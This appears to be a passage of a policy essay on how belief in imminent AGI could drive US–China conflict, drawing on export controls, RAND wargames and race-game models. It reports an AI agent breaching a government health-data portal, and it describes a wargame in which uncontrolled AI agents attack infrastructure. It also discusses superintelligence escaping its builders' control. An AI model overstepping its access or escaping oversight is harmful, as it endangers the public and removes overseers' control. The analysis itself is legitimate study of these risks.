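The arithmetic omits most of Beijing's other considerations. A war could become nuclear, and estimates cited by Chivvis put its cost to the world economy in the trillions of dollars. American companies would keep the chips they already have. China could not simply capture Taiwan's chip plants and run them, because they need machines, parts and expertise from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Beijing also claimed Taiwan long before AI was a concern, and its August 2022 exercises around the island came before the export controls. Chips could change the decision only for a leader who was already close to war and thought that the next few years of computing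 power would decide everything.

### The oil embargo of 1941

People who fear the controls often compare them to the American oil embargo on Japan. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from America and had reserves for less than two years. Its leaders decided to seize the oil fields of Southeast Asia while their navy still had fuel, and attacked Pearl Harbor in December to keep the American fleet from interfering.

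The comparison between chip export controls and the oil embargo on Japan fails in several respects. A data center can use the same chips for years, whereas a navy has to keep replacing the oil it burns. China's economy and army can function without Nvidia's latest products, and China makes some advanced chips of its own. Japan was already fighting a large war in China that it could not continue without fuel. It could pump oil from any field it captured, but a chip plant would soon stop working after being captured. Japan also had nothing like China's rare earths to bargain with, and neither Japan nor the United States had nuclear weapons.

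The chip controls are worse than the embargo on Japan in one respect, because the Biden administration set no condition that China could meet to regain access to the chips. Sullivan told The Wire China that strong controls "should not be up for negotiation". Japan knew what Washington wanted, chiefly withdrawal from China, though its leaders found that unacceptable. Trump's readiness to bargain over the chip controls appalls many supporters of the policy, but it gives Beijing a way to seek relief without using force. A ban written into law would leave less room for such bargaining.

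The comparison with Japan also fits better the more strongly a leader believes in AGI. A leader who thinks AI will spread over decades would see a chip shortage as an expensive nuisance, but one who expects AGI in two years and thinks computing power will decide who gets it would see every month without chips as time China can't recover, much like the oil Japan's ships used up.

### The case for the controls

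Supporters of export controls think they make conflict less likely because they give a leader who fears a rival's AGI an option besides attacking or doing nothing. Controls kill nobody, and a government can reverse them. The record so far supports this view. When the controls failed to stop some exports, the US government reviewed them, accused companies and wrote a stricter rule, but as far as anyone knows it did not turn to sabotage. Beall, who thinks AGI could be three years away, recommends controls alongside diplomacy with China.

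A longer lead could also make the leader more careful. If American companies are two years ahead instead of six months, they can spend several months testing a dangerous model, and a government that feels safe has less reason to panic. Buchanan makes a narrower claim, that a lead in computing power gives the United States time, and he says the country gets "zero points" if it wastes that time. But controls on China do nothing about the race among American developers. OpenAI, for example, would still feel pressure from Anthropic if every Chinese laboratory closed.

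Sullivan believes that the two governments can manage the rivalry. He told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the Biden administration had competed hard while using intensive diplomacy to prevent conflict, and that this approach could still work even if AI became very powerful. The meeting in Bali provides some evidence for his view, but it took place when AI was much weaker and few people in either government expected AGI soon.

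The lead may not last either. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls gave the United States time but pushed Chinese companies to do more with less hardware and to build an industry that doesn't need America. The Treasury feared this in 2021. If it happens, Washington will have lost its mild option, and an official who still fears a Chinese AGI will have only harsher ones.

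So far, the export controls have caused a trade conflict but no visible move toward a military one. This counts only weakly in their favor, because the controls leaked and Chinese leaders did not seem to think AGI was close, and both conditions made a military response less likely.

The November rule, whose 90-day deadline falls on February 17, 2027, makes the test harder. If the critics are right, China's replies should move beyond trade as its companies run short of computing power. Theft and sabotage should increase, or officials and military writers should start discussing Taiwan's plants or American data centers as part of the AI race. If the supporters are right, Beijing will keep to restricting minerals and negotiating, and American companies will use a longer lead to slow down and test their models. If the lead grows but those companies release new models just as fast, that would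 count against the claim that controls reduce the pressure to cut corners. If Beijing suddenly dropped its own limits on importing Nvidia chips, that would suggest its leaders had begun to think they were short of time.

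## Would a crisis between the United States and China be harder to control?

A government that would never start a war over AGI might still have to decide what to do about it during a confrontation that began over something else, most obviously Taiwan. Most attacks on nuclear facilities happened during wars that had begun for other reasons, so this possibility is worth taking seriously.

Leaders in a crisis often gain a lot by waiting. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had planned to retaliate if this happened, but he held off. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's permission, and the next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his nuclear missiles. Kennedy had some reason to hurry, because Soviet crews were getting those missiles ready, but the United States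 would still have been able to retaliate a week later. A leader who thinks a rival is weeks away from a decisive technology can't count on being able to retaliate later.

The same leader is likely to assume the worst when signs are ambiguous. A crisis would produce many such signs, because governments and companies that expect trouble move people, change routines and stop talking.

AI facilities would also be tempting targets. A data center is valuable to the rival but has few people in it, so a leader looking for a less provocative target than a city or a missile base might choose one. If the rival's armed forces use AI, the attacker can call the data center an ordinary military target. But the most important data centers are mostly inside the two countries, and bombing a nuclear power's territory would be a major escalation even in a war that had already started at sea.

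These pressures would be strongest on the government that expects to come second, which may see the crisis as its last chance to act from a position of strength. One side's patience doesn't help much if the other feels it has to act soon.

### From first signal to decision

Suppose Chinese coast guard ships begin stopping cargo vessels bound for Taiwan. The table shows how two American presidents might see the crisis as it unfolds. One doubts that AGI is near or would be decisive, and the other believes both claims.

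| Day | What Washington learns | The president who doubts | The president who believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chinese ships are stopping cargo vessels | Sends ships and opens talks | Does the same |
| 4 | A leading Chinese AI company has stopped publishing and recalled its staff from abroad, and its data centers are using more power | Assumes that it is preparing for sanctions | Wonders if it is close to automating its research |
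| 6 | A large American training run has failed, and engineers need two weeks to find out why | Assumes a fault until someone shows otherwise | Suspects sabotage to help China catch up |
| 7 | Advisers offer a choice between waiting for the engineers and disrupting the Chinese company's data centers | Waits | May think two weeks is too long |

Belief in imminent AGI makes no difference on the first day of the crisis, because the dispute is still about Taiwan. On days 4 and 6 it changes what the evidence seems to mean, and on day 7 it changes how much could be lost by waiting.

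Suppose the believing president thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the Chinese company is about to make a decisive breakthrough. Suppose too that the United States would lose 50 by disrupting the company's data centers, whether or not the fear is correct, and that two weeks would be enough to learn the truth. If there would still be time to act after two weeks, the expected loss from waiting is only 10, because the president would attack only if the fear proved correct. If the breakthrough would come first, the expected loss from waiting is one-fifth of what the United States would lose from the breakthrough, so an immediate attack looks better if that loss is more than 250.

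The president would prefer an immediate attack only if AGI seemed imminent enough to leave no time to check and decisive enough to make the loss look larger than 250. If American and Chinese ships were already firing at each other, the *additional* harm from disrupting the data centers might be 20 instead of 50, and the loss would have to exceed only 100.

The calculation assumes that the attack would work, which favors attacking. It also leaves out how officials in Beijing would interpret American behavior. If Washington disconnected its data centers from outside networks as a precaution, a Chinese leader might conclude that the United States expected retaliation for something it was about to do.

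### Kreps and Brundage on speed

If ambiguity is this dangerous, a shorter period before AGI might be better. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether it would be.

Kreps starts from the *security dilemma*, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed in 1978. What one state does to protect itself can make others feel less safe, especially if they can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones. She thinks AI makes this problem worse because the important progress is in data, private code and computing clusters, which rivals can't count the way they count missiles. Her precedent is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer the prospect of AGI remains unclear, the more chances governments have to misjudge each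 other.

She also expects AGI itself to help. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or what sanctions would do to the economy. Governments and companies would build their own systems but agree on how to test assumptions and present results. In a dispute over Taiwan, the two sides might then at least roughly agree on how likely a particular step was to lead to war.

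Brundage thinks the speed of the race is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners. By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if others did. Companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but outside testing now lasted from a few days to a few weeks. He accepts that better testing methods explain some of this change, but companies were still releasing models with faults that testing could have caught. In the strategy game that Axios described, the technology firms similarly stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally.

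A poorly tested system could start a crisis by doing damage abroad. Brundage also warns of a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before any human understands what is happening. Competition makes this more likely by pushing armed forces to automate before they are ready.

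The two arguments start from very different assumptions:

| | Kreps | Brundage |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, though systems with some of its properties may come sooner | Computers do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027 |
| Transparency | Major governments and rival companies can follow test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress | Outsiders can estimate a country's computing power, but have trouble telling who controls it and what they use it for |
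| What faster progress does | Shortens the period of confusion | Leaves less time for testing, diplomacy and decisions |

Kreps assumes that a visible race would keep the annual risk of a serious crisis down, while Brundage expects haste to raise it. If the ambiguous period lasts 20 years and the annual risk is 2%, the total risk is about 33%. Halving the period at the same annual risk reduces the total to about 18%, which supports Kreps. But if hurrying doubles the annual risk to 4%, the total returns to about 33%, and if it more than doubles the annual risk, hurrying is more dangerous than taking the full 20 years.

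Kreps's argument is most attractive if the alternative is decades of confusion. If Brundage is even roughly right about dates, that period will be short anyway, and accelerating would shorten it by perhaps a year, leaving the people who have to test the systems and negotiate over them with that much less time.

Her transparency condition is also hard to meet. She acknowledges that a state may suffer if it discloses its progress and its rival doesn't, and that China might conclude that secrecy gives it an edge. The editors ask whether competitive pressure makes openness less likely, and the cryptography discoveries of 2026 suggest that it might. American companies made those discoveries with unreleased models, so nobody in Beijing could have anticipated them by studying the models on sale. The companies had good reasons to withhold the details, and such reasons will probably become more common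 as the models improve.

So Kreps makes a better case for visible progress than for fast progress. Brundage also wants more visibility, through audits and monitoring of computing power, and neither would welcome a race that was both fast and hidden.

Another difficulty with her account is that the confusion may not end when AGI arrives. A Chinese leader in a crisis would have little reason to trust an American forecast, even one in an agreed format. James Fearon also doubts that AGI could predict whether a war would turn nuclear.

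### What players did in a simulated crisis

RAND researchers have run hundreds of the "Day After" games mentioned earlier, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. The games put players in something like the president's position. A typical game lasts two hours and has ten to sixteen players, who respond to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, then respond again after it takes a new turn.

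Two Moonshots, a scenario in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), is the closest to the question of belief in imminent AGI. RAND ran it six times. Players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company said it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked the government for support.

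All the players had the same reports, but they disagreed about what advantage AGI would give the country that got it first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but could make relations with China less stable in a crisis. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

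This is better evidence for the warning than most of the arguments about it, because it comes from people choosing between policies. But it is a weak test of cause and effect, because RAND didn't assign beliefs to the players at random. Players who already distrusted China may have been more likely both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to recommend a harsh response. A "more aggressive response" can also mean spending heavily on American AI, which is much less aggressive than an attack.

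In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the players' main problem was working out whom to blame for a cyberattack. Another report titled *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of the scenario that began in the spring of 2025. Of the 50 players, 7 were current or former senior officials, 10 were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They learned that an unknown attacker had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles.

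Players said that if China had carried out the attack, it would be an act of war, and the United States would need to respond forcefully to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the players would want China in a broad coalition. If an AI had escaped human control, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks before the AI spread. They thought they would have to choose between these responses, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

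In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. A government that had spent the week mobilizing against China would have damaged the relationship it now needed. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive action, so the lack of evidence would not necessarily have made them cautious.

They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centers that might be compromised. In a real crisis, though, a foreign government would see these precautions and might mistake them for preparations to attack.

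The players' response in this game depended on who they thought was behind the attack, and they could favor mobilizing against China without believing that AGI would be decisive. That belief would make the crisis worse because players could readily interpret an unexplained attack as a frightened rival's attempt to win the AI race.

### Why the games can't give odds

RAND's other games are less relevant to this question, but they show the size of the series. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report ten runs of a game about an AI-generated virus, with 119 people. Sytsma (2026), in another *Infinite Potential* report, draws on 26 games about economic disruption. Even hundreds of games would not provide the probability of war, because the designers choose the crisis. The Robot Insurgency team deliberately emphasized the loss of control over AI and adjusted the scenario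 slightly between runs.

Neither Two Moonshots nor Robot Insurgency had a Chinese team. The players advised an American president on how to respond to China, but no players had to decide how China would answer. The games could therefore show an American tendency toward escalation, but not a spiral between two governments. The players also had less at stake than real advisers, since recommending a dangerous step in a two-hour exercise risks some embarrassment rather than the destruction of a city.

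It is hard to know whether that makes players too aggressive or too relaxed, since small changes in a game's design can reverse the result. In the early 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists each developed games about nuclear war. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and the social scientists held back. The main difference between the games was that the social scientists' game was realistic enough to engage the players' emotions.

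Games with AI systems as players have a similar problem. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. Based on earlier research, they expected escalation, but the AI players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons.

An article in War on the Rocks argues that a game played only once or twice is useful largely for learning how and why the players reached their decisions. Read this way, Two Moonshots shows that well-informed people connect a belief in first-mover advantage with a willingness to risk stability. RAND doesn't claim to know how often a president would do the same.

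### What the models assume

A mathematical model avoids the quirks of individual players, but somebody still has to choose the payoffs. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a careful pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. One of them is certain to reach AGI first. Racing against a careful rival pays if

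**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

A is the value of reaching AGI first, and B is the value of coming second. A careful country's chance of beating a racing rival is x, which is less than half. The harm both countries suffer if either one races is c, which includes accidents, misuse and great-power conflict.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.25 and c is 10. Racing against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%. With a gap of 80 between first and second place, that is worth 20, twice the shared cost. The expected payoffs are:

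| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States is careful** | 60 each | United States 30, China 70 |
| **The United States races** | United States 70, China 30 | 50 each |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 50 each, although each would have got 60 if both had been careful. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a puzzle that RAND mathematicians devised in 1950.

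If the shared loss is 30, two careful countries still get 60 each, but either would fall to 50 by racing alone, so neither any longer has a reason to do so. A country that expects its rival to race should still race too. Cooperation therefore depends on trust, and being able to check what the other side is doing becomes much more valuable.

In the model, the gap between A and B represents how decisive the states believe AGI would be. If second place is worth 80 instead of 20, racing gains a state only 5, so mutual caution is stable even at the original cost of 10.

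In a second version of the model, the countries keep investing, round after round, until one of them reaches AGI. If each picks a pace and sticks to it, mutual caution is stable as long as

**((1 − p) ÷ p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F**

Here p is the chance that AGI does *not* arrive in a given round. C is a careful country's gain each round from ordinary AI when its rival is careful too, and F is its gain if it races instead.

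With the original numbers, the part in square brackets is 10. If each round is a year and both governments put the chance of AGI at 10% a year, caution has to give each of them about 1.1 more per year than racing. If they put the chance at 50%, caution has to give each of them 10 more per year, nine times as much.

At a shared cost of 30, the part in brackets is *minus* 10, and the effect reverses. When the chance of AGI is 10%, caution is still the better choice if it earns up to 1.1 less per year than racing, and when the chance is 50%, it can earn up to 10 less. So in this model, convincing governments that AGI is near speeds up the race if they mainly want to win, and makes restraint easier if they mainly fear a disaster.

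Other models give different answers because they make different assumptions. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as able to sabotage each other. In the model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the outcome worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation.

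Abraham and colleagues find that repeated play can support cooperation if the countries value the future enough and can punish cheating, so the two RAND studies differ on that point. Their model cannot produce sabotage because neither country has that option. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, restraint is stable in a single round only if the shared danger outweighs the gain from racing and each side expects restraint from the other.

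None of this measures the real values of A, B and c. A model can show that leaders will race or sabotage if they see the stakes in a certain way, and it can expose a belief that has more influence than people realized, but it cannot show that leaders do see the stakes that way.

Abraham and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. Both countries know the payoffs, agree about the risks and face the same rewards. Coming second carries no special advantage, although China might profit by copying an American AGI. The model also leaves out Taiwan, failed training runs and false alarms. War appears only as part of c, so the model is little help in judging whether two governments could stop a crisis after one of them had made a mistake.

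### An accident that looks like sabotage

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in November. *US v China* (2026), a Straits Times opinion article about AI starting a war nobody wanted, notes that the news broke on the second day of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. AI was one of the subjects of that visit, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

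Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. Suppose a similar agent gets into the network of a Chinese power company that supplies a large AI data center, during the standoff over Taiwan. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to an American AI developer. They know that American strategists have publicly recommended covert cyber sabotage of rival AI projects, and that the leading American AI companies brief the US government on their most sensitive discoveries.

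Washington says the intrusion was an accident, but it would say the same after a failed act of sabotage. If the technical evidence fits both explanations equally well, an investigator who initially put the chance of sabotage at 5% will still put it at 5%, and one who began at 60% will stay at 60%. The same intrusion could therefore be seen as an embarrassment in Canberra and as close to an act of war in Beijing. This problem goes beyond the difficulty of judging a rival's progress, which critics raised against MAIM, because Beijing could know exactly how advanced American AI was and still misread the incident.

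The company's silence could make the crisis worse. If it had not told its own government, American officials might sincerely deny that any American system was involved, and then have to retract the denial a few days later. The denial would then look like a deliberate lie to a suspicious Chinese official.

Ambiguity can also help to keep the peace. A Chinese leader who didn't want a war could accept the American explanation without quite believing it, and avoid having to retaliate. Governments can do the same when they suspect real sabotage. But the leader has to think it's safe enough to let the matter pass. A leader who expects American AGI within months, and sees the intrusion as part of an effort to stop China from catching up, may not think so.

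The Australian breach happened to a friendly country in peacetime and caused no international crisis, but it shows how slowly the facts can reach a government. Australia took about three months to learn that an American AI agent had been inside its systems, whereas the Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, from the morning Kennedy saw the photographs of the missiles to the day Khrushchev agreed to remove them.

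## Does the danger justify skepticism about near-term AGI?

If a leader who expects AGI within months could mistake an accident for an act of war, the world might be safer if fewer leaders expected it. People who find this persuasive tend to draw one of three conclusions, often without noticing which:

- AGI is not near.
- Advisers should not tell officials that AGI is near.
- Officials should not do anything drastic because they believe AGI is near.

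A person can accept one of these and reject the others. For example, a scientist who expects AGI in 2028 may oppose bombing any country over it, and an adviser may believe a forecast but keep quiet about it.

The danger of believing that AGI is imminent is not evidence about when it will arrive. It is a good reason for officials to avoid drastic action and a much weaker reason for advisers to stay silent. If an earthquake forecast would cause a deadly stampede, scientists should think carefully about how to announce it, but the danger of a stampede doesn't make the earthquake less likely. Similarly, AI research won't slow down just because a president would react badly to its success. The belief may even help make itself true, since investors who expect AGI pay for the data centers that could bring it closer.

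### How sure should a government be?

The danger does affect how much evidence a government should demand before it acts. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *q* that its fear of a rival's AGI is correct, and that an attack would work. Attacking is then worthwhile only if

**q > W ÷ (W + L)**

W is what the government loses by attacking needlessly, and L is what it gains overall by attacking when the fear is correct. If L is 100 and a needless war with a nuclear power costs 300, the government should be at least 75% sure. A precaution that did as much good, but wasted only 5 if the fear was wrong, would be worth taking at about 5%. (The earlier model gave a threshold for war of about 1% in one case, but only because it assumed that war was cheap.)

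An official who puts the probability of near-term AGI at 20% can prepare for a rival's AGI and still refuse to attack. That estimate should depend only on evidence about AI and what it could do. If the official lowers it to 2% because war is terrible, they will also skip cheap precautions.

### The case for doubt

Lindsay, who puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at about zero, first points to who profits from the idea of AGI. AI companies need enormous sums for data centers, and he cites a forecast of $3 trillion in American investment by 2029. Investors will fund them more readily if they expect a machine that can do everything. The same companies call for safety rules, which would make it harder for new competitors to catch up. Defense contractors and the officials who buy weapons benefit from warning that China or Russia might win the race. He thinks something similar happened with cyberwar,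 when talk of catastrophic attacks drew attention away from everyday espionage.

He also finds the literature contradictory. Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Eric Schmidt and others, describes AI as both a source of world order and a destabilizing force. It also describes leaders who can't trust their best intelligence and machines that kill with almost no uncertainty. Anything follows logically from a contradiction, so a story that contains one can justify any policy, including an attack.

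His third objection, taken from the philosopher John Haugeland, is that computers don't care about anything. He argues that a machine without commitments can't make the judgments about goals and values that war requires.

The profit motive is a good reason to discount what company leaders say, but they can still be right, so it is better to check their predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who had assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

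So the people Lindsay distrusts did exaggerate, but people with less to gain made larger errors in the other direction. Todd isn't neutral either. He argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of falling for hype. His scores also cover short-range predictions about what models can do, and don't test whether AGI would win a war.

Lindsay's argument about judgment holds up better, because faster progress doesn't show that a machine cares about anything. But the argument gives more reason to doubt that AGI would be decisive than to doubt that it is near. A system that cares about nothing might still do most office work by 2028. If it couldn't supply judgment in war, an army that used it would still depend on human commanders, and the army's advantage would be smaller than a frightened rival expects.

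Another argument for doubt doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and it works only if AGI would not be decisive. A government can't take back a needless war, but if it responds late to a rival's AGI, it may still be able to copy the technology, buy it or bargain. So wrongly doubting that AGI is near looks safer than wrongly believing it. If the first state to build AGI gained a permanent advantage, however, a late response could be as irreversible as a war. The argument therefore depends on the doubts about decisiveness that James Fearon and Alex Weisiger raised, and anyone who shares those doubts has much less reason to worry about when AGI will arrive.

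### The case against doubt

Officials who dismiss AGI are unlikely to prepare for it. Robert Johnson had his studies of a Chinese bomb ready months before China tested one. If a government began studying AGI only after a rival announced it, its officials would have to do the same work in a few days, while frightened.

One government's doubt also doesn't change its rival's mind. Suppose Washington dismisses AGI and Beijing expects it. American companies keep building larger models, and American politicians keep talking about dominance, which they mean as an economic slogan. Chinese leaders think the United States is about to gain permanent superiority. Because Washington doesn't see what they have to fear, it doesn't reassure them, and it may not protect its data centers very well. Although American skepticism would make an American attack less likely, it could therefore increase the risk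 of a Chinese one.

The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a commentary from the think tank CNAS, recommends humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible, but says policymakers should still take precautions against the worst outcomes. This uncertainty is also a reason not to attack, since nobody knows enough about AGI to justify starting a war over it.

### Should advisers keep quiet?

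Clark describes a dilemma for advisers. If they explain in depth how powerful AI may become, policymakers may become "AGI-pilled", or convinced of the technology's enormous importance, and therefore more likely to attack. If advisers mostly avoid the subject, they have to hope that powerful AI creates stability when it arrives.

Lindsay would count Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as an interested party, and warning that belief in a product could start a war does make the product sound powerful. But the dilemma is based on RAND's analysis and doesn't depend on Clark's motives.

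If advisers inform leaders, the danger depends on what the advisers tell them. A leader who is AGI-pilled in Clark's sense believes both that AGI is near and that it would be decisive. An adviser can report good evidence that AGI is near while explaining why it might not defeat a nuclear arsenal. An adviser can also explain that a government might lose control of its own system. In RAND's Two Moonshots game, that worry was associated with more willingness to compromise.

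A leader may still remember only the alarming parts of a balanced briefing. Advisers can reduce that risk by repeating themselves, but they can't remove it.

If advisers keep quiet about AGI, leaders will hear about it from headlines, company salespeople and foreign intelligence instead of from a careful briefing. In November 2026, Defense One, a news site for national security readers, reported in the headline of Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Silence in Washington also would not calm Beijing, and it would leave a few companies knowing more than the elected government about a matter of war and peace.

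AGI is also unlikely to create stability by itself. A president who has never thought about the technology probably won't trust its advice during a crisis.

Informing leaders about AGI is risky, but not informing them is worse. RAND's abstract, reprinted in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, urges strategists and decision-makers to consider seriously how the temptation to attack could make the period before and after AGI dangerous. They can hardly do that if nobody discusses AGI with them.

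### "The Manhattan Trap"

One can also argue for restraint without doubting AGI. Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument, as the racers do, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They conclude that a state that believes all this should not want a race.

They write about superintelligence rather than AGI because a country might gain from AGI by spreading it through its economy, even if another country built it first. They think superintelligence would be decisive only if it made military power grow very quickly, since rivals could match or disrupt a slow advance, and if the new capabilities could defeat nuclear deterrence. A state trying to win such a race would face three dangers.

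**War.** If an American project could cancel China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders would see it as a threat to their country's existence. They might judge that an attack with cyber or conventional weapons would stay limited, and prefer that risk to certain defeat. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States could avoid this:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
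- The United States might hide its project. They think this is unlikely to work, because the data centers, power use and supply chains would be so large.
- China might think it could win. But then the race would have to be very close, and the Americans would have no spare time for safety.

Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal the research, the United States gains little by going first, but if China can't, it has more reason to attack. Very strict security would also concentrate the work in a few places, which would make a single attack more damaging.

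Their list leaves out the possibility that China fully understands the threat but still doesn't dare to attack. The United States held back in roughly this way over China's bomb in 1964, and China would have a much stronger reason to do so because its opponent has nuclear weapons. So war is a serious danger on their assumptions, but easier to avoid than they suggest.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if a superintelligence would give its builder a decisive advantage, losing control of it would be both worse and more likely, though they don't estimate how likely. A system that could overpower every foreign army could also overpower the country that built it. To get so far ahead of all its rivals, it would have to improve extremely fast, leaving engineers little time to check that their methods of control still worked. A race would also draw money and researchers away from that work.

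Many Americans who want to race hope to protect liberal democracy from authoritarian rule. But if superintelligence would let one country dominate the world, it would also let the people who controlled it dominate that country, and it would make a coup much easier. Those people might be the heads of a company, the leader of a government project or part of the security services. A well-designed system might refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers are supposed to do, but deciding which orders it should refuse would take time and public debate, and a secret race allows little of either.

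This danger should worry American supporters of racing most, since it threatens the liberal democracy they want to defend. China has no liberal democracy to lose, but the Communist Party's leaders might not like a general or a company running a machine more powerful than the party.

### Why they think restraint could last

Katzke and Futerman deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They call it a *trust dilemma*: each side would rather hold back if the other does, but would race against a rival that races. They illustrate it with these payoffs:

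| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| **The United States races** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner must still survive the three dangers. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *r*, holding back is worth 10r to it and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r). With these payoffs, holding back is better if r is more than one-ninth, or about 11%, so it requires only a little trust.

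The model by Abraham and colleagues can produce the same kind of game, but it treats the shared loss from racing and the prize for being first as separate quantities, so a more decisive AGI only makes racing more attractive. They note that linking the two could change the results. Katzke and Futerman give a reason to link them: the more power an AGI gives its owner, the more harm it can do if it escapes or the wrong people seize it. A president who came to think superintelligence was more powerful might then become less willing to race for it.

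### The racer's reply

A supporter of racing can accept all of this and still argue that restraint fails if the rival doesn't also show it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a blunt version of this argument: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

Katzke and Futerman provide the best example themselves. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers that just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds, because building has the lower chance of disaster.

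They answer that the 20% isn't fixed. If inspections brought the chance of a secret Chinese project below 10%, the United States would do better to hold back. That is true, but restraint then depends on how good the inspections are.

These payoffs also make holding back alone seem easy, since a state whose rival races scores just one point less by holding back than by racing too. Someone who favors racing would say that living at the mercy of a superintelligent enemy is a catastrophe. If that outcome is worth −20 instead of 0, holding back is the better choice for the United States only if it is more than 72% sure that China will too. If winning alone is also worth 8 instead of 2, the figure rises to 91%. The game is still a trust dilemma in both cases, but holding back now requires much more trust.

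Katzke and Futerman could defend the small gap by saying that a race between two countries would end almost as badly as defeat. But they also assume that governments see being at an enemy's mercy as the worst outcome. Many leaders would probably risk a race rather than accept that.

Much therefore depends on whether inspectors could recognize a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because it would need the largest data centers and would look different from civilian AI. They concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, and that more efficient or widely distributed training would make a superintelligence project harder to detect. The distinction between civilian AI and a superintelligence project looked clearer in December 2024, when they wrote, than it does now. Companies such as Anthropic develop commercial AI and use AI to speed up their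 own research, so an inspector might struggle to tell the two kinds of project apart.

Supporters of racing must also show that China will race if the United States doesn't. China's policy so far has emphasized spreading AI through the economy, which gives this claim only limited support. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kritik Bakış, 2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who used to build AI systems for the US government, predict that if the United States reached superintelligence first, China would probably start racing overnight. An American race could therefore draw China into a competition it might not otherwise have joined.

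*The Selfish Moratorium*, from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, similarly argues that under certain conditions a pause can serve a state's own interest, but it leaves open whether those conditions hold today. Neither Katzke and Futerman nor those who favor racing have settled that question. But *The Manhattan Trap* shows that a government can expect superintelligence to be decisive and still have strong selfish reasons not to race for it.

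### How officials could go wrong

Officials can make a serious mistake even if they are right about the date:

| | Officials expect AGI soon | Officials dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI is near** | They assume that it must also be decisive, and attack or cut safety corners when they could have bargained | They have no plan, poorly protected laboratories and no idea how frightened the rival is, and they panic when the evidence arrives |
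| **AGI is not near** | They attack, or start a crash program, over a machine that nobody is about to build | They neglect the harm that less capable AI can do, and stop looking for signs that they might be wrong |

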